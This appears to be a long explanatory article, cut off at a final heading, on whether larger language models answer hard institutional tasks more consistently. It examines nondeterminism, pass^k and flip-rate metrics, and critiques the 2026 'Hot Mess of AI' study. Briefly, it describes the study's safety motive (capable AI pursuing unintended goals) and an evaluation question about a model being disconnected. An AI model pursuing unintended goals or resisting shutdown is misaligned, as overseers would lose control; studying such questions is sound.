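# Does scaling improve the consistency of language model answers on hard institutional tasks?

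## What consistency means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It may give different answers to the same question. Consistency is the degree to which its answers, or the results of its work, stay the same when it repeats a task. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. A model can be right most of the time and still be unpredictable in any single case, so researchers measure the two separately. Models have become far more accurate as developers have made them larger, but whether they have also become more consistent, especially on hard tasks, is disputed.

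The dispute matters most for institutional tasks, meaning work that an organisation has to do under rules or professional standards, such as deciding a benefit claim, advising a client or grading an exam. The files are often long. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested models on questions about the annual reports of three American banks, each report 1.4 to 1.7 million characters long. Rules bind the person doing the work, even when the customer wants something else. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulated customer-service tasks governed by written company policies. In one, a traveller asks to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases) has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

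Many institutional cases also depend on judgements about which competent professionals disagree. Yao and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by rewriting each task until only one outcome was possible. This makes scoring simpler, but it also makes the tasks easier than the work many offices do. Institutions also have a duty to treat like cases alike. Khatchadourian and Franco give the example of a bank that must show its regulator that identical customer profiles lead to identical credit decisions. A good average score does not satisfy this duty, because an office that grants one borderline claim and refuses an identical one has wronged somebody, whichever decision was correct.

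### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that when a setting called temperature is above zero, the software picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, and that at zero it should always pick the most likely token. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already picked, so a single different word early on can lead two runs to different conclusions.

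Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all chance variation in practice. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have made every run identical. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

The underlying reason is that computers round the numbers they store, so the order in which they add them affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering report from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and others explain why the order changes from one request to the next. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how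 busy the server is, so the text one user receives can depend on how many other people are using the service.

The engineers asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The model has 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is used to measure a model's size. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

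Differences in rounding are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. They ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition, though the competition has so few problems that a handful of changed answers moves the score considerably. The two models that answered without long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic the variation almost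 disappeared, which makes it fairly clear that rounding was the cause.

An institution that runs its own model can get identical output for identical input, while one that rents a model over the internet usually has to accept what the provider's server returns. Identical text is also a stricter standard than most decisions need. For example, the two versions of Feynman's birthplace are worded differently, but both are true. Atil and colleagues therefore separately score agreement of the raw text and agreement of the answer a program extracts from it. A claimant cares about the answer, though an auditor may care about the raw text.

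### Rerunning a task and rewording it

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their terms from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They use "consistency" for what happens when the same input is run again under the same conditions, and "robustness" for stability when conditions change. Paraphrasing a request counts as a change in conditions, so robustness covers the expectation that a customer should get the same service whether they write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

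*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in one experiment. The study asked 20 short factual questions in three framings each, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat, and ran every version 20 times. It then split the total spread of answers into the spread within a single framing and the extra spread that appears only when the framings are pooled. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within a framing was several times the extra spread, so most of the variation was present even when the wording stayed the same. The mainstream commercial models showed very little variation of either kind, but the questions were short and mostly easy (whether goldfish have three-second memories, for example), and a long case file gives far more room for wording to affect the answer.

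To treat like cases alike, an institution needs a model that gives the same answer when it sees an identical file again and when two files differ only in irrelevant details. The second property matters because no two applicants write the same words. Setting the temperature to zero only fixes the answer to one exact input, so the answer may still change if the applicant's name is different or the paragraphs are reordered.

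A model's answers can also vary without any defect in the model. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent respondent can give conflicting answers if the question has several reasonable readings, or if it forces a choice between options about which the respondent has no preference. Both conditions are common in contested cases. When the rules for a claim are unclear, a model whose answers split evenly may be reflecting that ambiguity. Claimants with the same case still receive different outcomes, but the remedy would be a clearer rule or a human decision.

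High accuracy can hide poor consistency. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study, tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that made no errors when they finished failed to finish at least one of their three runs. A conventional benchmark, which runs each model once, could have ranked some of these among the best.

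### Success over repeated runs

Researchers use three success rates for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, and its average over tasks is the model's accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for work such as customer service, where every run reaches a customer.

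Pass@1 doesn't measure how consistently a model solves each task. A model that always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four has the same expected pass@1, 0.6, as a model that solves each of the ten with probability 0.6.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.017 |

For model B, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.4⁸, or about 0.999. An office using model A could learn which kinds of case to leave to its staff. Model B can fail on any case, but someone who can recognise a correct result could nearly always find one among eight attempts.

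Real models fall in between. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single run and about 25% on all eight runs. If it had behaved like model A, it would have solved 61% on all eight. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task on each run, it would have solved about 2% on all eight. So GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably but others only on some runs.

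Newer agents still show the gap. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in software products, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded in at least one of three runs on 87.62% of tasks and in all three on 58.82%, so its results were mixed on nearly 29% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.97% and 57.59% on the same two measures.

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) labels GPT-4o's 25% as pass@8, which is impossible because the chance of at least one success in eight runs cannot be lower than the chance of success in one. The method of estimation also matters when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs on a task. To estimate pass^3, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose three runs from the six successes (20) by the number of ways to choose three from all ten (120), which gives 0.167. Cubing the success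 rate of 0.6 would give 0.216, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrates.

### Flip rate and answer entropy

Computing a success rate requires an answer key, which contested cases lack. Other measures depend only on whether the answers agree. The modal answer is the one a model gives most often when asked the same question repeatedly, and the flip rate is the share of runs that give a different answer. Answer entropy measures how widely the answers vary. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. It is zero when all the runs agree and rises as the runs spread across more answers.

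Suppose a model decides the same claim ten times, granting it in eight runs and refusing it in two. The flip rate is 0.2 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.50. If one of the two refusals becomes a referral to a supervisor, the flip rate stays at 0.2 but the entropy rises to 0.64, because the two minority runs now give different answers.

A model that refused every valid claim would score perfectly on both measures, because neither depends on whether the answers are correct. A model can also fail a task on every run but give a different wrong answer each time, in which case its pass/fail result never varies even though its flip rate is high. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being in error.

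### Why a better model can vary more

The arithmetic of pass-or-fail tasks produces a pattern that is easy to misread. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the chance of success. The average score is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance, the average squared distance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is zero when a model always fails and zero when it always succeeds. In between it rises to a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. (Rabanser and colleagues divide by this maximum to build their outcome consistency score.)

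When a model rarely succeeds at a hard task, improvement at first makes its results less consistent. The variance is 0.0475 at a success rate of 5%, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.0475 at 95%. On easy tasks, where the success rate is already above one half, improvement makes results more consistent. Ordinary progress would therefore increase inconsistency on hard tasks and reduce it on easy ones, so this pattern alone is not evidence that larger models are becoming erratic.

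The argument has limits. A new model may go directly from always failing a task to always passing it, and a benchmark score made up of many such jumps would rise with no extra variance. The argument also covers only success and failure. A weak model that guesses among four options already has a high flip rate, and may become steadier as soon as it starts to improve. Greater variance also does not make a model less dependable in every sense, because the chance of succeeding on all k runs always rises with p. But the next result becomes harder to predict, which is a disadvantage for a manager deciding whether to rely on a system without checking it, even if the old system was predictable only because it always failed.

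Khanal and colleagues report a result that is compatible with the p(1 − p) argument but does little to test it, because it measures differences between tasks rather than between runs of one task. They ran ten models on 396 tasks of different lengths. In the strongest models, the variance in success was at least 2.37 times as great among long tasks as among short ones, while in the middle tier the ratio was at most 1.26. They read high variance as a mark of capability. However, model A above would show a large spread across tasks even though its result on each task never changes, and model B would show none.

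### Three things called scaling

In its narrowest sense, scaling means adding parameters within one family of models that otherwise share a design. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters by the share of their error that changes from run to run. Comparisons of this kind come closest to isolating the effect of size.

People also speak of scaling when they compare newer models with older ones, as Rabanser and colleagues do across 24 months of releases. This comparison may be more useful to someone choosing a product, but it cannot isolate the effect of size, because newer models also differ in their training data and methods, and companies often keep parameter counts secret.

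A third usage of "scaling" refers to having the model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Hägele and colleagues rightly analyse this separately from model size. Extra steps let a model catch mistakes, which could make it more consistent, but they also add places where two runs can diverge, as in the rounding experiments of Yuan and colleagues.

Some comparisons fit none of these senses. Khatchadourian and Franco found that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters produced identical text in 100% of runs at temperature zero, while one with 120 billion did so in 12.5%, and they describe an inverse relationship between size and consistency. Their five models came from five different developers, with 16 runs per condition, and one of the two models that scored 100% was made by IBM, where both researchers work. They also counted any difference in characters as a failure. The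 result is a useful warning to a bank that needs reproducible text from a particular model, but it provides very little evidence about how scaling a model affects its consistency.

### Where the worry came from

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured in a blog post that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that their actions fit a single consistent set of goals less well. His evidence was a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Some ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken behaviour they did not understand for incoherence. The survey did not measure repeated answers,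 but he and Hägele's group tested the idea that way three years later.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) also raised concern. The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Smaller models with less training in following instructions often avoided a question or gave an unusable answer, where larger models with more of that training gave a plausible wrong one. "Less reliable" in the title refers mainly to this and to errors on questions people find easy. Answers became more stable under rewording, tested with 15 phrasings per task, though pockets of variability remained. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering.

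## The 2026 study that found more random errors on hard questions

The best-known evidence that larger models become more erratic on hard tasks comes from *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They did the research in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sohl-Dickstein, whose conjecture the study tests, is a co-author.

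Many AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system will competently pursue a goal its makers never intended. Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable systems will fail that way or as a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal at all, so the kind of errors models make mattered more to them than the number. An office that wants to know how often a model will change its decision on the same claim is asking a different question, and much of the later confusion about the study comes from overlooking the difference.

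### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The study splits a model's error in a way that statisticians have long used:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats in the same way on every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and divide it by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

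The result ranges from 0, where the model repeats the same errors every time, to 1, where none of its error is systematic.

Coding tasks are the simplest case because a program either passes an automatic test or fails it. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The earlier models A and B both have an accuracy of 0.6 on ten tasks. Model A always fails the same four tasks, so its total error is 4, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B has a 0.6 chance of passing each task. Its total error is also 4, but variance accounts for 0.24 per task, or 2.4 in total, so its error-incoherence is 2.4/4 = 0.6. When two models are equally accurate, the one with the higher error-incoherence has failures that are harder to predict.

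For multiple-choice questions, the researchers treat each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. The error of a run is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. The model's central answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities over all runs, rescaled to add up to one. Bias is the error of this central answer, and variance is the average distance of the runs from it, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. The researchers found broadly the same patterns with the Brier score, which uses squared differences instead of logarithms.

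Statisticians usually apply this split to many versions of a model, each trained on different data or on the same data in a different order, to find out how much chance in training affects the results. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly, which makes their ratio relevant to consistency. Calculating the ratio requires an answer key, as calculating a success rate does, and the researchers assumed that theirs contained no mistakes.

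### Thirty runs of every question

The researchers ran each question at least 30 times in nearly all their tests. They took 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge in 57 subjects, and also used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. They also used SWE-bench, where an agent tries to repair a fault in a real software project and automatic tests check the repair. The agent had up to 250 messages and one hour for each of the 500 tasks. The researchers also asked questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

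On one of these safety questions, about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it is not typical. But models also changed their answer at least once on a large share of GPQA questions.

Some of the measured variance on MMLU and GPQA comes from differences between the prompts rather than from chance in the model. Each prompt began with a few sample questions and their answers, and the researchers used ten different selections of these, with three runs for each. The variance therefore reflects both consistency and what Rabanser and colleagues call robustness. A bank that always sends the same instructions with a file would see only part of this variation.

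The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All of them can reason at length before answering, and their makers have since released much stronger models. The researchers used only Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, for the main size comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models appear mainly in the tests of reasoning length.

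### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To separate easy questions from hard ones, the researchers sorted them into five equal groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about each. This measure of difficulty is rough, but Qwen3 models of all sizes were less accurate on questions with longer reasoning, which supports using it. On GPQA, however, average reasoning length was about the same across the three hardest categories assigned by human experts. "Hard" in this study means hard for Qwen3, and a person might sort the questions differently.

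Accuracy improved with model size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose in the hardest group, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They repeated the comparison on GPQA and again found a rise in the hardest group.

Error-incoherence can rise even while variance falls. Language model errors tend to shrink as a power of model size, and the researchers estimated this rate separately for bias and variance. If squared bias is proportional to N^−a and variance to N^−b, where N is the number of parameters, then variance divided by squared bias is proportional to N^(a−b). When a is greater than b, error-incoherence climbs towards 1 even though both bias and variance are shrinking. In the Qwen3 results, bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance shrank much more slowly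 on hard questions than on easy ones. In the hardest group, variance shrank more slowly than bias.

Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see:

| | squared bias | variance | total error | error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Large model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The large model has half as much error and varies less from run to run, yet its error-incoherence is higher. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both drop as models grow. The paper therefore found that variance becomes a larger share of a shrinking error on hard questions, not that larger models give more varied answers. Graham and colleagues re-measured the same data by how often the answers disagree and found that the larger models were more consistent.

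The appendix extends the comparison to two other families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On MMLU, the ratio in the hardest group tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. On GPQA, the researchers report that it tended to rise with size in the hardest group across the three families. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that in the same plots Gemma 3's ratio fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise.

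These extra results are weaker evidence than the Qwen3 ones. Neither family reasons at length by default, so the researchers had to prompt the models to work step by step. On GPQA they also had to leave out the sample questions, because the models copied the samples' short format. Some answers were still unreadable. The researchers scored those as if the model had given every option the same probability, which affected the logarithmic and squared versions of the measure differently. Each family also comes in only a few sizes (Gemma 3 has four, from 1 to 27 billion parameters), so one unusual model can change the direction of a trend.

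Larger models in these families made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, their remaining errors were no more systematic than those of smaller models, and perhaps less so. Size also had a small effect compared with reasoning length, which predicted the ratio much better when the researchers fitted both at once.

### Small models trained to walk downhill

The rise with model size was clearest in an artificial experiment in which the researchers trained their own models. They wanted to know whether a model learning to pursue a goal first gets the goal right or first becomes good at pursuing it.

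The researchers began with a quadratic function of four variables, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b). Its graph is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at b. They made the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, which makes it awkward to descend. A simple hand-written program then started from random points and walked downhill in steps of a fixed length. They recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each.

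Next they wrote every position and the step that followed it as a string of digits, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the step from the position. The models ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, so even the largest was thousands of times smaller than Qwen3 32B. In the final test, each model received a starting position and predicted 2,048 steps in a row. After each prediction, software added the step to the current position and gave the model the new position. Nothing corrected the model if it strayed, so early mistakes could carry it further from the right path.

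Larger models predicted single steps better and followed the correct path for longer. Both bias and variance, measured by where the walks ended, fell as models grew, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose. The smaller models tended to lose the path and get stuck, which kept their variance low. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably.

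RobertM objects that the small models ended up in the wrong place because they lacked the ability to reach the right one, not because they had a wrong goal, so their bias is a poor stand-in for the deliberate pursuit of a bad objective. In a reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers defended the experiment by arguing that patterns in how error shrinks with size often carry over from toy systems to highly capable ones. That has been true of total error, but it is much less certain for the balance between bias and variance, and the mixed results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 suggest that patterns in this balance don't carry over neatly.

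The researchers also used these models at temperature zero, so a second run from the same starting point should repeat the first. The variance they report therefore has to come from differences between the 4,096 starting points. A comparable measure in an office would show how widely a model's errors differ from one file to another. It wouldn't measure consistency in the sense of whether the model decides the same file the same way twice.

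### The survey of scientists

The paper also presents Sohl-Dickstein's survey as a separate line of evidence. It reports 15 participants, not 14. Four listed the entities, five ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The participants did not know the hypothesis, and each rater received the entities in random order. These precautions were sensible, but eleven raters are very few. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, calls the survey "neat" but finds the arguments too weak to support the conclusions in a significant way.

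The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its size. Raters had to judge both how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that an entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. A thermostat has one simple goal and Google has many, so a thermostat looks more coherent by the first criterion, but Google's parts don't necessarily work against each other.

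For the 2026 paper, the researchers reversed the coherence rankings and labelled the result error-incoherence. But the raters had not judged errors, or the share of errors that varies between runs. The survey records an intuition about intelligent beings and organisations, so it is not evidence about whether a model gives consistent answers.

### Longer reasoning and less predictable errors

The evidence on reasoning length is much stronger. For each model, Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by average reasoning length, or by number of actions for SWE-bench, and computed error-incoherence for each group. The ratio rose with length on GPQA, SWE-bench and safety questions, and with the number of steps in the downhill walks. The steepness of the rise varied. On SWE-bench, for example, o3-mini had the lowest ratio but the sharpest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. On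 GPQA, the Qwen3 models all had nearly the same ratio at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

The researchers say the rise holds in every setting. That claim needs a small qualification, because for the multiple-choice safety questions they plotted only the question sets with a noticeable trend. They reported more complete results for the open-ended versions, where models answer in their own words. These have no answer key, so the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how widely the 30 embeddings were spread. The spread grew with reasoning length in almost all the question sets. This is in one way the study's most direct test of consistency, because it doesn't involve dividing by total error. But it also counts differences in wording that may not change the substance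 of an answer.

An obvious objection is that reasoning length is a proxy for difficulty. Models reason longer about hard questions and make more mistakes on them, and it would be no surprise if those mistakes were scattered. A LessWrong commenter called the result trivial for this reason, and Hägele and colleagues concede that it is perhaps unsurprising.

They had run every question at least 30 times, so they could test the objection by dividing each question's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both halves had the same question and therefore the same difficulty. Accuracy was also nearly the same, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning. The same happened on SWE-bench when they divided each task's runs by the number of actions.

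This is good evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. The comparison is also easier to interpret than the one between model sizes. If a larger model is more accurate, its lower total error can by itself raise the ratio. Here the two halves had similar accuracy, so a higher ratio means that the failures were less predictable, as with model B compared with model A.

The comparison does not establish that long reasoning causes the variation. A model may write more on runs where its answer is already uncertain, just as an agent takes more actions when its first repair fails. Wrong options may also be easier to argue for at length than in a few lines. Long runs would then spread over more answers because of how the question is built. Settling this would require changing only the length of the reasoning.

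The study's closest test of this varied reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a user allow or request more reasoning. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Runs that happened to turn out long, however, had much higher error-incoherence. This contrast fits the idea that an unusually long run is a symptom of trouble. An institution could treat such runs as a warning sign and send those cases to a member of staff, but the study gives it little reason to limit reasoning in all cases.

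The researchers do not know why the two effects differ. They suspect that larger budgets make models better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent, the opposite of what successful self-correction would produce.

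*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a later post on LessWrong, offers another explanation. Its author thinks that agents lose track of instructions they received early in a long task, and proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. The idea is plausible for long coding sessions, and it would matter for case files in which a decisive fact appears on an early page. It is less convincing for GPQA, where each question is only a few lines long. The post reports no results from the test.

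### Criticism and revision

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes an agent that is confused or works against itself. The study uses it to mean the share of error that comes from variance, so a model can be incoherent in one sense but not the other. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would almost never do anything wrong but would score nearly 1 for incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent. Another commenter added that acting at random is the best strategy in some games, and that the measure could class a player who does this well as highly incoherent.

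RobertM also argues that the study's results on size are mixed and, if anything, suggest that larger models are more coherent. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which RobertM accepts as technically true but considers selective. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but corrected the post after another user objected that the results do not support this either. RobertM largely does not dispute the finding on length and says that the researchers could have honestly reported it.

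In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the study's researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the researcher listed things the study had not measured, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

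A later reply in the same discussion announced changes to the blog post and apologised for the team's haste in writing it, but defended the paper. The reply's author argued that two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the survey and the downhill walks, show a robust rise, and that only the Qwen3 results are mixed. This helps the paper less than it seems to, because the survey did not measure errors and the walks did not repeat the same case. Only the Qwen3 results come from language models answering the same questions many times.

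Hägele and colleagues are more careful in the revised blog post. They originally wrote that larger models do not reliably reduce incoherence "on hard problems". They now write of "error incoherence", call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent", and drop the reference to hard problems. They describe the result on length as their most robust, and they added a paragraph on limitations explaining that they can measure bias only where a task has a well-defined target. They now use "error-incoherence" in the paper's abstract too, but they still state there that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily believe the stronger claim.

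### How the result reached hospitals and employers

Some readers, including Szczesny in *Another nail to the coffin of full business automation*, took the blog post as support for a general rule that larger models fail less predictably. Szczesny used the rule to argue that language models will not run whole businesses. Szczesny did not limit the rule to hard questions or state it in terms of a share of error.

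A newsletter article, *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, goes further, saying that smarter models fail more unpredictably "on the tasks that matter". It applies this to hospitals using AI to decide which patients to treat first, universities using it to detect plagiarism, and companies using it to screen job applicants. It says they all assume that AI makes systematic errors, which staff can learn to recognise, and that the study has shown this assumption to be false.

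Hägele and colleagues did not test models on patient records, student essays or job applications. Their result on size comes from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and the rise appeared only in the group of questions that took the longest reasoning. Models could be less consistent in triage and hiring because the files are longer, if the finding on reasoning length carries over. They could also be more consistent, because an organisation can supply written criteria and fixed instructions, which would remove some of the variation that the researchers introduced by changing the sample questions.

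The article also misreports the result. Accuracy rose fastest with model size on the hardest questions, but the article says larger models became less reliable there. It then questions the habit of using the most powerful model for the most important work. Judging by the study's benchmarks, an employer who therefore chose a smaller model for difficult cases would get more wrong answers. The article says that the gap between recognising the right answer and producing it widens with size, but the original blog post made that remark about the models that walked downhill.

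The article is also wrong that nobody can audit random errors, since an office can measure the flip rate on its own files. The article's first advice is to run any important request twice and compare the answers, which is a simple form of this audit and a sensible precaution. It will catch some unstable decisions, but two matching answers may still both be wrong.

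## The same data measured in other ways

Hägele and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could check whether larger models had become less consistent in the ordinary sense. Graham and colleagues did so in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They found that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. On the hardest questions in the same data, the largest models changed their answers less often than the smallest.

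### How the ratio treats right and wrong answers

In the comparisons of model size, each run ended in a single letter. Hägele and colleagues converted the letter into probabilities of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, they replaced each 0 with 10⁻¹². A run that misses the correct answer therefore has an error of −log(10⁻¹²), or about 27.6, and a run that gives the correct answer has an error of almost 0.

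Because every miss costs the same, Graham and colleagues could reduce the formulas to simple counts. Let g be the share of runs that give the correct answer, m the share that give the modal answer, and L the cost of a miss, 27.6. Then, approximately:

error = (1 − g) × L

bias² = (m − g) × L

variance = (1 − m) × L

Dividing variance by error cancels L, so the ratio for one question is (1 − m)/(1 − g), the share of runs that differ from the modal answer divided by the share that are wrong.

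The measured bias depends on how the study calculates a model's central answer. A geometric mean multiplies probabilities, and each factor of 10⁻¹² lowers an option's probability so much that the most frequent answer ends up with nearly all the probability, even if it led by a single run. When that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero, and the study counts the error on that question as variance.

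Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code. The flip rates can be calculated from the counts.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Flip rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.940 |

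In the top row, one run misses the correct answer, and only that run departs from the modal answer, so the ratio is 1/1. In the second row, eight runs miss the correct answer but only one departs from the modal answer, so the ratio is 1/8. Each model repeated one answer in eight of its nine runs, so the two are equally consistent, but the first gets the highest possible incoherence score and the second gets one of the lowest. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options, as if guessing, gets a lower incoherence score than the model that is right eight times in nine.

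Once the correct answer is clearly the most common one, the ratio for that question stays at about 1, whether the model gets it right in 60% of runs or 99%. The Brier score, which Hägele and colleagues also used, reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a model's answers are split between the correct option and one wrong option, the Brier version of the ratio equals the share of correct answers, which is 0.89 in the top row and 0.11 in the second. For a single SWE-bench test, the ratio equals the chance of passing, p, because the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p. In both cases, a more accurate model must have a higher ratio on a single question.

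### A steadier model with a higher ratio

The ratio for a whole set of questions is roughly the number of runs that differ from the most common answer to the question, divided by the number of runs that give a wrong answer.

Suppose a small model and a large model each answer ten questions ten times. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to four of the questions and is right seven times in ten on the other six. The large model is right nine times in ten on every question.

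| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 90% |
| Runs that miss the correct answer | 58 | 10 |
| Runs that depart from the modal answer | 18 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 18% | 10% |
| Error-incoherence | 18/58 = 0.31 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The large model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, yet its ratio is more than three times as high as the small model's. The small model's ratio is low because the four questions it always gets wrong add 40 misses to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If it answered those four correctly every time and nothing else changed, its ratio would rise from 0.31 to 18/18, or 1.0, while its flip rate would stay at 18%.

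By one strict standard, the large model is less consistent than the small one, because it changes its answer at least once on all ten questions and the small model does so on only six. An office has to decide whether it cares about the total number of changed answers or the number of questions on which the answer ever changes.

RobertM raised a similar objection in February 2026 in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, using the example of an imaginary model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias. Graham and colleagues add that the problem arises when multiple-choice questions are scored in the ordinary way, and that it could by itself produce the rise with model size that the study reported.

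### Fewer changed answers on the hardest questions

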